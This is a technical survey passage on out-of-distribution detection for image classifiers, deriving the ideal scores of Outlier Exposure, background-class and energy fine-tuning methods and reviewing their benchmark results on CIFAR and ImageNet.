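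Bitterwolf and colleagues offer an explanation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform random noise has a density of 1 everywhere. The ideal discriminator between ID images and noise is therefore

$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|i)+\lambda}$$

which is strictly increasing in $p(x|i)$. So even a perfect density model is equivalent to a discriminator whose training outliers are television static. Learning to tell photographs from static gives a detector little reason to rank a photograph of a frog above one of a house number.

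They tested this on CIFAR-10 with two density models, PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder, and a discriminator trained against noise. All three separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly. On seven other test sets, the average AUROC was 45.9% for the discriminator, 57.1% for PixelCNN++ and 58.0% for the autoencoder, so none of them is a usable detector. The discriminator and PixelCNN++ failed on different test sets, with AUROCs of 71% and 7% on house numbers but 35% and 89% on photographs of classrooms.

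The results differ because the equivalence assumes unlimited data, and no realistic amount of noise would be enough here. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. The chance that every number in a noise image is within a tenth of the brightness range of the corresponding number in a given photograph is at most $0.2^{3072}$, or about $10^{-2147}$. The discriminator is therefore never trained on a noise image that resembles a photograph, and nothing in its training determines how it should rank two photographs.

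Two results from Hendrycks and colleagues fit this explanation. When they used ID images distorted with noise as training outliers, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD images no better than before. But when they fine-tuned PixelCNN++ to give real photographs from the web a lower density than CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%.

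Blanchard, Lee and Scott had already noted in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010) that rejecting low-density inputs is optimal if the novel inputs are spread evenly over the region where ordinary ones occur, and can be arbitrarily bad otherwise. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same fact to defend density models. If the OOD data are uniform in the space where the density is computed, the density has the best possible AUROC, so density models could work in the right space.

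The choice of space matters because a density depends on the coordinates. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and the ID density is $2x$, so that 0.9 scores as much more familiar than 0.1. If we describe the same data by $u = x^2$, the density becomes $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere, and every point gets the same score. The density ratio stays the same, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. Finding a space in which unknown images are evenly spread therefore requires knowing something about those images, as choosing training outliers does.

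### Adding a background class

A classifier with $K$ classes can also learn from outliers directly. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) add an abstention class and train on a large, uncurated set of outliers labeled with it, using ordinary cross-entropy over the $K+1$ classes.

At an image $x$, a fraction $1-p(i|x)$ of the training labels are then the background class, and the rest are divided among the real classes according to $p(y|x,i)$. By the averaging rule, the ideal network gives each real class $k$ the probability $p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i)$ and the background class $1-p(i|x)$.

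We can turn these outputs into a score in two ways. Subtracting the background probability from 1, as Thulasidasan and colleagues do, gives

$$s_1(x) = p(i|x)$$

Taking the largest probability among the real classes, as MSP does, gives

$$s_2(x) = p(i|x)\,\max_k p(k|x,i)$$

The score $s_1$ is equivalent to the binary discriminator. The score $s_2$ is high only if the image resembles the ID data more than the outliers and the classifier is also confident about its class.

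### Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure has no extra class. Hendrycks and colleagues train the classifier to be as uncertain as possible about the outliers, using the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log f_k(x)\Big]$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when an outlier gets probability $1/K$ for every class. In most of their image experiments they took an already trained classifier, fine-tuned it with this loss for 10 epochs with $\lambda = 0.5$, and used MSP as the score.

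The averaging rule applies again, with $\lambda$ as the ratio $p(o)/p(i)$. The ID images contribute an average target of $p(y|x,i)$, and the outliers contribute $1/K$, so the ideal output is

$$f_y(x) = p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i) + \frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}$$

and MSP becomes

$$s_3(x) = p(i|x)\Big[\max_y p(y|x,i) - \frac{1}{K}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}$$

The loss adds the same amount to every class, so an ideal network still predicts the class it would have predicted without outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that if the classes had very different sizes, one could train outliers toward the class frequencies instead of $1/K$. The loss would then add more to common classes, which could change the prediction on an image that resembles the outliers.

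Comparing the formulas for the scores shows that

$$s_3(x) = s_2(x) + \frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}$$

Outlier Exposure gives a small bonus to images that look like outliers because it forces the probabilities of the $K$ classes to add up to one. Without a background class to absorb the probability that an image is an outlier, that probability has to go to the real classes.

This also means that a score isn't tied to one training method. If we train a network with a background class, we can compute $s_3$ from it by adding $1/K$ of the background probability to the largest real-class probability. We can't recover the background probability from the output of Outlier Exposure, because we can't tell from that output how much of a low confidence comes from each cause.

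$s_3$ does not describe some newer variants, because they change the target for outliers. *AOE* (2026) replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction, obtained by dividing the logits by a learned temperature above 1 before the softmax. An infinite temperature would bring back the uniform target. At a finite temperature, the term $(1-p(i|x))/K$ is replaced by one that depends on the class and on the network's prediction.

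### Energy fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score, also train a version with outliers. In a classifier trained in the usual way, the gap between the energies of ID and OOD images may be too small, so they fine-tune the network to widen it. They choose two margins, $m_{\text{in}} < m_{\text{out}}$, and add two penalties to the classification loss. The penalty for an ID image is the squared amount by which its energy $E$ exceeds $m_{\text{in}}$, and the penalty for an outlier is the squared amount by which its energy falls below $m_{\text{out}}$.

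In the ideal case, these penalties don't interfere with classification. The softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so the network can learn $p(y|x,i)$ through those differences and satisfy the energy penalties through the logits' overall level.

For an image with energy between the margins, the average penalty is

$$p(i|x)\,(E-m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-p(i|x))\,(m_{\text{out}}-E)^2$$

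Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$E = p(i|x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-p(i|x))\,m_{\text{out}}$$

The ideal energy is thus a weighted average of the two margins. Outside the margins, only one penalty applies, and it pushes the energy back between them. With made-up margins of −20 and −10, an image with $p(i|x) = 0.9$ has an ideal energy of −19, and one with $p(i|x) = 0.55$ has −15.5. The score is the negative energy, so it strictly increases with $p(i|x)$ and is therefore equivalent to $s_1$.

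This is surprising because the energy score was meant to approximate the log-density of the ID data up to a constant. Training it as a density would require an integral over all possible images, which nobody can compute. Fine-tuning with outliers avoids the integral, but the resulting score no longer approximates the log-density.

### Two images, three scores

An example with $K = 10$ classes shows how the scores differ. Image A clearly comes from the ID data, but the classifier gives no class a high probability. Image B could well be an outlier, but if it is ID, its class is fairly clear.

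| | $p(i\|x)$ | Top class, $\max p(y\|x,i)$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.460 |
| Image B | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.485 |

A scores much higher than B on $s_1$, slightly higher on $s_2$ and lower on $s_3$. A's $p(i|x)$ is 1.64 times B's, while B's top-class probability is 1.6 times A's, so the product is slightly larger for A. For $s_3$ we first subtract $1/K = 0.1$ from the top-class probabilities, which leaves 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B. B's value is now 1.75 times A's, which is enough to give B the higher score. This is why Bitterwolf and colleagues describe $s_3$ as putting more emphasis on the classifier than $s_2$ does.

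The difference between $s_2$ and $s_3$ shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, $s_3$ exceeds $s_2$ by at most 0.001. If A and B had the same probabilities with that many classes, $s_3$ would be 0.4501 for A and 0.4405 for B, so A would score higher on both. The two scores rank this pair differently only if there are fewer than 35 classes. On ImageNet-1K, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are practically the same score, unless many ID images have a top-class probability close to 0.001.

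The weight of the outliers in training also matters. For $s_1$ it makes no difference to the ranking, but $s_2$ and $s_3$ combine $p(i|x)$ with another number, so its actual value counts. If the density ratios of A and B stay the same (9 and about 1.22) and only $\lambda$ changes, the scores are:

| $\lambda$ | $s_2$, image A | $s_2$, image B | $s_3$, image A | $s_3$, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
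| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.568 | 0.479 | 0.597 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.440 | 0.460 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.303 | 0.427 | 0.366 |

B wins on both scores at $\lambda = 0.5$, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for images, and A wins on both at $\lambda = 2$. They chose $\lambda$ mainly so that fine-tuning would hardly affect the classifier's accuracy, but it also sets how much the detector relies on $p(i|x)$ compared with the classifier's confidence. Two papers that report "Outlier Exposure" with different values of $\lambda$ are therefore using different scores.

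### Coins and poker chips

Bitterwolf and colleagues constructed a case in which $s_3$ fails completely. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, and the other has a national design. Half of the training photographs of each country's coins show the common side and half the national side. The training outliers are photographs of poker chips, which are easy to tell apart from coins.

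The ideal classifier is certain about a national side and gives every country the same probability for a common side. With 20 countries, the scores are:

| Photograph | $p(i\|x)$ | Top class | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Poker chip | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

(The paper prints $p(i|x) = 1$ and $s_3 = 1$ for the poker chip, which must be slips.)

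A detector using $s_1$ or $s_2$ separates coins from chips perfectly, although the gap on $s_2$ is narrow. On $s_3$, common sides and chips score the same. Half of all ID images are common sides, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts the chips, and the FPR is 100%. The AUROC is 75%, because national sides score higher than the chips and common sides score the same as them.

Choosing a different score after training would not help a network trained with Outlier Exposure. The loss trains the network to give every country equal probability on both common sides and chips. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it also doesn't train the network to record the difference between them in the overall level of the logits.

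The example also shows that $s_2$ and $s_3$ can differ in how well they detect OOD images even when their values are close, as they are at 1,000 classes. If 1,000 countries used the euro, the common side would have an $s_2$ of 0.001 and the chip 0. The two scores would still differ by at most 0.001 on any image, but only $s_2$ would separate the common side from the chip. The case is extreme because the classifier has no information about the class of half the ID images.

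A milder version is plausible on ImageNet-1K, which has many similar classes. A clear photograph of a dog that could be any of five breeds might have $p(i|x) = 1$ and a top-class probability of 0.2. Its $s_2$ and $s_3$ are then both about 0.2. Another image might probably be an outlier, with $p(i|x) = 0.25$, but have a top-class probability of 0.9 if it is an inlier. It scores about 0.23 on both, so $s_2$ fails as well, and only $s_1$ gives the dog the higher score.

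The classifier's confidence is useful when the training outliers don't represent the OOD images the detector will receive. Suppose a detector for CIFAR-10 was trained with house numbers as outliers and receives a photograph of a guitar. The guitar looks nothing like a house number, so the network will probably put $p(i|x)$ close to 1, and $s_1$ accepts it. But if the classifier's top probability among the ten classes is 0.3, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are both about 0.3, which is low enough to reject the image. In experiments with house numbers as outliers, adding the classifier's confidence helped in most cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend $s_2$ as the safest choice when nothing is known about the OOD images, though they leave open whether it is fundamentally worse than $s_3$ in some situations.

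### ID images among the training outliers

Outlier collections can contain ID images, just as test sets do, but the derivations take the training outliers as given. For their CIFAR experiments, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and removed the pictures that appear in CIFAR. Since CIFAR was selected from that collection, many other pictures of cats and trucks presumably remained. They later offered a subset of 300,000 images in their code repository, *outlier exposure*, from which they had also removed the CIFAR classes.

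The formulas above show what such images do to an ideal detector. Suppose a share $q$ of the training outliers is distributed exactly like the ID data. The outlier density is then $(1-q)\,p(x|o) + q\,p(x|i)$, and dividing $p(x|i)$ by it gives a new density ratio:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{(1-q)+q\,r}$$

This is still strictly increasing in $r$ as long as $q$ is below 1, so the ranking by $s_1$ doesn't change. Blanchard and colleagues used the same argument to show that a detector can be trained on an unlabeled mixture of ordinary and novel examples without knowing the proportions. If the mixture comes from the inputs the system receives, the detector adapts to the novelties that occur there, which training on a fixed collection of outliers doesn't guarantee.

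But the ratio can no longer exceed $1/q$, which flattens the upper end of the scale. The next table gives $p(i|x)$ with equal weight on ID images and outliers. The last column assumes 32% contamination, the share of ID images in ImageNet-1K-OOD. Using that dataset's classes as training outliers without checking them would give roughly that much contamination.

| Clean outliers | 10% ID images | 32% ID images |
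|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With clean outliers, the odds of being ID are 11 times higher for an image at 0.99 than for one at 0.90. With 32% contamination, they are only 1.2 times higher. An ideal network would still rank the two images correctly, but a real network makes estimation errors, which are more likely to reverse the ranking when the gap is smaller.

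Contamination also shrinks the differences in FPR between detectors. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images accepts a share $0.95\,q + (1-q)\times\text{FPR}$ of the contaminated outliers. With $q = 0.32$, a detector with an FPR of 20% on real outliers accepts 44.0% of the training outliers, and one with an FPR of 30% accepts 50.8%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 6.8, so it is harder to tell from the training data which detector is better. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that any shortfall on the mixture can become up to $1/(1-q)$ times as large on the novel examples.

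Contamination can change the rankings by $s_2$ and $s_3$, because these scores depend on the value of $p(i|x)$ and not only on its order. With 10% contamination, $p(i|x)$ drops from 0.90 to 0.83 for image A from the earlier example and from 0.55 to 0.54 for image B. Their values of $s_2$ become 0.417 and 0.436, so B now ranks above A.

Even the ranking by $s_1$ can change if the ID images among the outliers favor some classes. Suppose that 10% of the outliers for a CIFAR-10 detector are dogs, distributed like the dogs in CIFAR-10, where dogs are also 10% of the images. Equal numbers of dogs then have each label, so the ideal discriminator can never give a dog more than 0.5. A clear dog that would score 0.99 with clean outliers now scores 0.50, while an unclear image of something else rises from 0.55 to 0.58. Because dogs are a tenth of the ID images, the detector also has to accept at least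 half of them to accept 95% of ID images, so the threshold must drop to 0.5 or below for every class.

In general, if a class makes up a share $a$ of the ID images and its members make up a share $b$ of the outliers, images of that class can't score much above $a/(a+b)$ on $s_1$. With 1,000 classes, very little contamination is enough to lower a class's scores substantially. For example, ImageNet-1K-OOD includes the class *king vulture*, whose images all belong to the ImageNet-1K class *vulture*. If its 1,000 classes served as training outliers, king vultures would be one outlier in a thousand, about the same share as vultures have of the ID images. An ideal discriminator would then give a typical vulture a score of about 1/2, even if all other outliers were clean. Overlapping classes contaminate the outliers unevenly, so this case seems more realistic for ImageNet than an even mixture.

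### What the derivations assume

These results all concern ideal networks, which minimize the average loss exactly at every possible image. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that a real network may approach this solution arbitrarily slowly, and that its architecture and training can favor some solutions over others. Two methods with equivalent ideal solutions can give very different results in practice, as the noise discriminator shows. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues compared trained networks for the methods that use real photographs as outliers, they found mostly small differences.

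The ideal solution is also undefined for images that could come from neither the ID data nor the outliers, because Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero and the loss does not constrain the output. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend outliers whose distribution covers every possible input. Uniform noise does this in theory but is useless in practice, so it matters more whether a training set of realistic size contains images similar to those the detector will receive.

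$p(i|x)$ is defined by the two collections of training images, whereas people sort test images into ID and OOD by the any-object rule. A photograph of a dog from another dataset is ID by that rule, but if photographs in that dataset look different from the ID training images, $p(x|i)$ may be tiny and an ideal discriminator would reject the dog. The discriminator can use any difference between the collections, even one unrelated to content. Bitterwolf and colleagues observed that if the outliers are resized with a different method from the ID images, the discriminator reaches 100% accuracy in training and fails on new OOD images. Its estimate of $p(i|x)$ is correct for the training data but depends on how the images were processed.

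One response is to include ID images among the outliers on purpose. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that outliers from a separate dataset lead detectors to overfit to covariate shift. It follows a benchmark whose unlabeled outlier set also contains images of ID classes, so the network has to separate ID from OOD images by what they show. The method must identify the ID images and stop treating them as outliers, or it will train the network to reject a dog because of the dataset it came from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further and argues that training with outliers still leaves these detectors with the wrong aim.

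## Whether these methods behave alike when trained

Ideal networks trained with outliers score images by $s_1 = p(i|x)$, or by $s_2$ or $s_3$, which also depend on the classifier's confidence. Real networks only approximate this, so in 2022 Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained the methods to compare them.

### The 2022 experiments

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID datasets and 8.9 million OpenImages photographs, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, as training outliers. The outlier-trained methods all used a 40-layer Wide ResNet and the same data augmentation. Most trained for 100 epochs, with two outliers for every ID image. Energy fine-tuning started from the trained plain classifier and ran for 10 epochs. The Mahalanobis detector, included for comparison, used networks that its makers had published.

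One of the methods was their own baseline, a single network with one output per class and an extra output for $p(i|x)$. The class outputs learn from ID images only, and the extra output learns to separate ID images from outliers. The two tasks affect each other only through the layers they share.

There were seven test sets for CIFAR-10. This table gives the mean FPR over all seven and the four individual results that differ most, in percent:

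| Method | Score | Mean | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | MSP | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 53.4 | 76.0 |
| Mahalanobis | distance | 36.7 | 21.0 | 57.2 | 48.9 | 80.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | $s_3$ | 15.2 | 9.6 | 54.1 | 42.3 | 0.5 |
| Energy fine-tuning | $s_1$ | 18.6 | 10.4 | 65.6 | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Background class | $s_1$ | 18.8 | 2.4 | 72.0 | 56.4 | 1.0 |
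| Background class | $s_2$ | 16.5 | 7.5 | 55.2 | 44.6 | 6.3 |
| Shared discriminator | $s_1$ | 19.6 | 4.7 | 77.5 | 53.9 | 0.9 |
| Shared discriminator and classifier | $s_2$ | 16.0 | 8.6 | 58.8 | 42.8 | 1.8 |

On average, the outlier-trained methods perform similarly to one another and much better than the plain classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same in four other settings: CIFAR-100 with OpenImages as outliers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, and a nine-class version of ImageNet. Averaged over all five settings, the plain classifier had an FPR of 60.8%, while Outlier Exposure, the background class and the shared discriminator, with any of the three scores, had FPRs between 18.4% and 19.6%.

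### What the mean hides

The other three test sets for CIFAR-10 were classroom photographs and two kinds of synthetic noise. Every outlier-trained method accepted at most 2.1% of each, and usually none, so nearly half of the test sets in the mean cannot separate the methods.

On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure lowered the mean FPR from 67.6% to 35.0%, but all of the improvement came from house numbers, classrooms and noise. On the two harder sets, the FPR stayed at 77.4% for Tiny Images and rose from 80.6% to 84.6% for CIFAR-10 images.

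The CIFAR-10 images are a hard test because they come from the same collection as the CIFAR-100 images and look much like them. A discriminator trained to separate CIFAR-100 from OpenImages can succeed by recognizing the appearance common to both CIFAR datasets, and the shared discriminator seems to have done this. Used alone, it accepted 95.3% of the CIFAR-10 images, about the share it would accept if it could not distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

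With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the shared discriminator accepted only 4 of 10,000 OpenImages test photographs (0.04%). OpenImages contains many photographs of cars, dogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector that judged images by their content should have accepted far more.

Changing the outliers made a large difference on CIFAR-10. Outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR, share its look. With them, Outlier Exposure accepted 26.1% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 54.1% when the outliers came from OpenImages. Tiny Images also contains many pictures of the things in CIFAR-100, which probably accounts for some of the gain. (Its makers have withdrawn the collection because it contains offensive images, which is why Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages for their main results.)

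### The score matters more than the loss

If the derivations describe real networks, methods with the same score should resemble each other more than methods with different scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained most of the OpenImages methods five times with different random seeds, which makes it possible to check. These are average FPRs with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, in percent:

| Score | Method | Mean of six sets | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
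|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | Background class | 31.1 | 11.9 | 93.9 |
| $s_1$ | Shared discriminator | 32.2 | 13.4 | 95.1 |
| $s_1$ | Energy fine-tuning (one run) | 35.9 | 39.5 | 92.8 |
| $s_3$ | Outlier Exposure | 35.2 | 45.3 | 83.5 |
| $s_3$ | Background class | 35.6 | 40.3 | 83.4 |
| $s_3$ | Shared discriminator and classifier | 33.2 | 36.2 | 83.2 |

Methods with the same type of score give similar results. A network trained with a background class behaves like Outlier Exposure when scored with $s_3$, but like the discriminator when scored with $s_1$. Energy fine-tuning matches the other methods in its group on CIFAR-10 images but not on house numbers, perhaps because it trained for only 10 epochs or because its loss approaches the ideal more slowly.

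The two scores therefore have similar means but do well on different test sets. Using $s_1$ instead of $s_3$ lowers the FPR on house numbers by 23 to 33 points and raises it on CIFAR-10 images by about 10. Which score has the better mean depends on the mix of test sets. On CIFAR-100, $s_1$ had the lower mean FPR, by 1 to 5 points. On CIFAR-10, $s_3$ did, with five-run means of 15.5% to 16.4% against 19.2% to 20.5% for $s_1$. The standard deviation between runs was mostly below one point, so these gaps are real, but they are small compared with the gain over the plain classifier.

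A training setting can matter more than the choice of method. On CIFAR-100, raising the weight $\lambda$ of Outlier Exposure's outlier loss from 0.1 to 1 lowered the mean FPR from 52.4% to 35.0%, mostly because the FPR fell on noise and house numbers. On CIFAR-10, the weight made little difference. A new method that beats Outlier Exposure by a few points may do so because $\lambda$ was poorly chosen for Outlier Exposure.

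### One network or two

Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained the discriminator and the classifier as two separate networks and multiplied their outputs, which did worse than sharing one network. With $s_3$, the mean FPR on CIFAR-100 was 41.9% for separate networks and 33.1% for a shared one. On CIFAR-10 it was 21.4% and 16.1%.

They explain this by the benefit that each task gets from the other. The results suggest a narrower explanation for CIFAR-100, because the separate discriminator was nearly as good as the shared one when used alone, with mean FPRs of 32.5% and 31.9%. The gap opened only when its output was combined with the classifier's:

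| CIFAR-100, FPR on house numbers | Alone ($s_1$) | Combined with a classifier ($s_3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate discriminator | 14.3% | 69.4% |
| Shared discriminator | 10.8% | 37.6% |

A discriminator used alone only has to rank images correctly, but in $s_3$ its actual values matter. Suppose it gives most ID images 0.9999 and most house numbers 0.99. This ranking is correct, but multiplying the classifier's confidence by 0.9999 or 0.99 changes almost nothing, so the ranking by $s_3$ depends almost entirely on the classifier. The separate discriminator probably had this problem. When Bitterwolf and colleagues combined the shared discriminator with an independently trained plain classifier, the mean FPR was 33.4%, almost the same as for the fully shared network. So the advantage of sharing came from the discriminator.

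In these experiments, the shared networks' classification accuracy was 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than the plain classifier's, which is about the variation between runs.

### Poor outliers and few labels

The methods stop behaving alike when the outliers are a poor guide to the test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the experiments using only house numbers as outliers. All the outlier-trained methods then rejected house numbers almost perfectly, but they did much worse on everything else. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the mean FPRs were:

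- 46.3% for the shared discriminator and classifier with $s_2$, and 73.0% for the discriminator alone
- 63.0% for the background class with $s_2$, and 54.3% with $s_1$
- 63.7% for Outlier Exposure

A plain classifier has about 66% on the same seven test sets, so Outlier Exposure gained almost nothing from these outliers. Using the classifier's confidence improved the poor results of the shared discriminator but made those of the background class worse.

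Much of the spread comes from one test set, uniform noise. The shared network with $s_2$ accepted none of it, Outlier Exposure accepted 92%, and the background class accepted 98.5% or more with either score. Without the noise, the shared network's lead over Outlier Exposure shrinks from 17 points to 5. A network can't learn how to treat noise from house numbers, so this part of the result may be chance.

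The discriminator has a practical advantage when few images have labels, because it needs to know only that an image is ID. In another experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels of only every tenth CIFAR-10 image. Outlier Exposure could use only those 5,000 ID images, while the shared network also used the other 45,000 to train its discriminator. The mean FPR was 86.4% for Outlier Exposure and 29.7% for the shared network with $s_2$, and classification accuracy was 72.5% and 86.7%, respectively. Some of this gap comes from the amount of data rather than the method, since the shared network was trained on ten times as many ID images. But the ideal formulas don't show that the shared network can use unlabeled ID images and Outlier Exposure can't.

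### A small version of ImageNet

The fifth setting used larger photographs and a ResNet-50. Its ID dataset was Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet-1K's animal classes into nine broad classes such as *dog*. The remaining ImageNet-1K classes served as outliers.

| Method | Mean FPR | Flowers | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 36.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 73.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | 4.3 | 21.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
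| Background class, $s_2$ | 4.8 | 23.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Shared discriminator and classifier, $s_2$ | 2.6 | 12.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

(The mean also includes two kinds of noise, on which all four methods had an FPR of zero.)

These results are less impressive than they look. The training outliers include ImageNet-1K's cars and airliners, so the networks had trained on things they were supposed to find unfamiliar. ImageNet-1K has very few flower classes, and the outlier-trained methods made many errors only on the flower set. The shared network's advantage over Outlier Exposure also comes entirely from that set.

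### What the experiments can establish

The 2022 results support the claim that the score and the outliers explain most of the differences between these methods. They are weaker evidence of how well any of the methods would work in practice, because four of the five settings use 32 × 32 images and each setting tests one network design. For the experiments with Tiny Images as outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues used published networks for the plain classifier and several of the rival methods, so training was less uniform across methods than in the main comparison.

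Nobody checked the test sets by hand for ID images either, and the rates of zero on classrooms show why this matters. *Chair* is a CIFAR-100 class, and classrooms are full of chairs. By the any-object rule, most of the 300 classroom photographs are ID and a good detector should accept them. The plain classifier accepted 78.3% and every outlier-trained method accepted none, which the benchmark counts as perfect detection. (At 32 × 32 pixels a chair may be too small to recognize, so the photographs could be fair tests after all.)

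Training with outliers can also do harm that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them with Outlier Exposure. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most test sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But it lowered classification accuracy by more than 10% on images of the familiar classes that looked different from the training images. A network trained to make low-confidence predictions on images outside the CIFAR-10 collection may also make them on an unusual photograph of a dog.

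### Outlier training at ImageNet scale

*OpenOOD v1.5* has no results for outlier-trained methods on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues say this is because outliers that don't overlap with the test images are hard to find, and because no such method had succeeded at that scale. In the first version of the suite, the training outliers shared classes with the test images, which silently turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

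Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet-200, using 200 ImageNet-1K classes as ID and the other 800 as outliers. Outlier Exposure helped much less than it had on CIFAR. It raised the AUROC of MSP from 83.3% to 84.8% on the two test sets with classes close to the ID ones, NINCO and the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, but lowered MSP's AUROC from 90.1% to 89.0% on three easier sets. ASH, a post-hoc score that discards most of a late layer's activations, reached 93.9% on the easier sets without any outliers. They concluded that outliers help mainly when they resemble the test images.

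Even the gain of 1.5 points may be overstated. ID images make up 41.6% of the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. If they are spread evenly over the ImageNet-1K classes, four out of five show one of the 800 outlier classes, so about a third of that test set would show things that Outlier Exposure had learned to reject.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, did train a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet-1K with outliers. They tried two sources, the Places scene photographs and YFCC15M, a set of 15 million photographs from the web. The AUROCs on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, using the maximum logit as the score, were:

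| Training | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.3 | 75.1 |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M | 79.4 | 72.6 |

Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 98.6%. To find out why the gain disappeared on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared the strongest activations in the networks' last block. The 300,000 web images used as outliers for CIFAR produced activations much like those of the test images, but neither Places nor YFCC15M did so for ImageNet. They argue that no readily available collection covers everything that can fall outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

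ID images among the outliers could be another cause. More than half of the Places test images show an ImageNet-1K object, and the share in the whole collection is unlikely to be much lower. Outlier Exposure would then train the network to be unsure about plates, poles and seashores, which it is supposed to recognize. Training on Places with and without these images would show how much they matter.

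Some methods generate outliers instead of collecting them. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) compared several on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, again with the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark as the test set. MSP on a plain classifier had an FPR of 58.3%. The paper's own method, ASCOOD, had an FPR of 56.1% or 57.9%, depending on the loss. Dream-OOD, which makes outliers with an image generator, had 55.7%. VOS and NPOS, which also use synthetic outliers, did slightly worse than MSP.

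### A large improvement in 2026

The first strong result on ImageNet-1K in these comparisons comes from Shen, Fang and colleagues (November 2026). In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with outliers from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K. They compared their method, RecOE, with eight others that use outliers. Nearly all ran for four epochs, but VPC, whose result they copied from the VPC paper, ran for five. The test sets are iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

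| Method | Uses outliers | Mean FPR | AUROC | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 75.2 | 76.7 | 68.7 |
| Mahalanobis++ | no | 49.5 | 88.1 | 68.7 |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 66.9 | 79.9 | 74.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 61.9 | 81.6 | 75.9 |
| DivOE (deliberately varied outliers) | yes | 60.1 | 82.0 | 75.7 |
| VPC (fixed reference points for features) | yes | 56.5 | 84.7 | 76.1 |
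| RecOE | yes | 36.3 | 91.1 | 75.7 |

Apart from RecOE, all the outlier-trained methods had FPRs between 56.5% and 70.1%, and the best improved on Outlier Exposure by only about 5 points. Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers, beat all of them, even though it ran on a classifier about 7 points less accurate than the fine-tuned ones. A standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of about 76%, so this comparison probably understates how well the post-hoc scores perform.

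RecOE works with the features in the network's last layer instead of the logits. It learns two low-dimensional subspaces, one that captures how ID features vary and one that does the same for outliers. For a feature vector $z$, scaled to length one and centered, and a subspace with basis $U$, the reconstruction error is the squared length of the part of $z$ outside the subspace:

$$E(z; U) = \|z - UU^\top z\|^2$$

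The score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the ID subspace. Ignoring centering, suppose the ID subspace is the first of two feature axes and the outlier subspace is the second. An image with features (0.8, 0.6) has an ID error of 0.36 and an outlier error of 0.64, so its score is 0.28. An image with features (0.6, 0.8) scores −0.28. Fine-tuning trains the network and the subspaces together so that each kind of image fits its own subspace and not the other.

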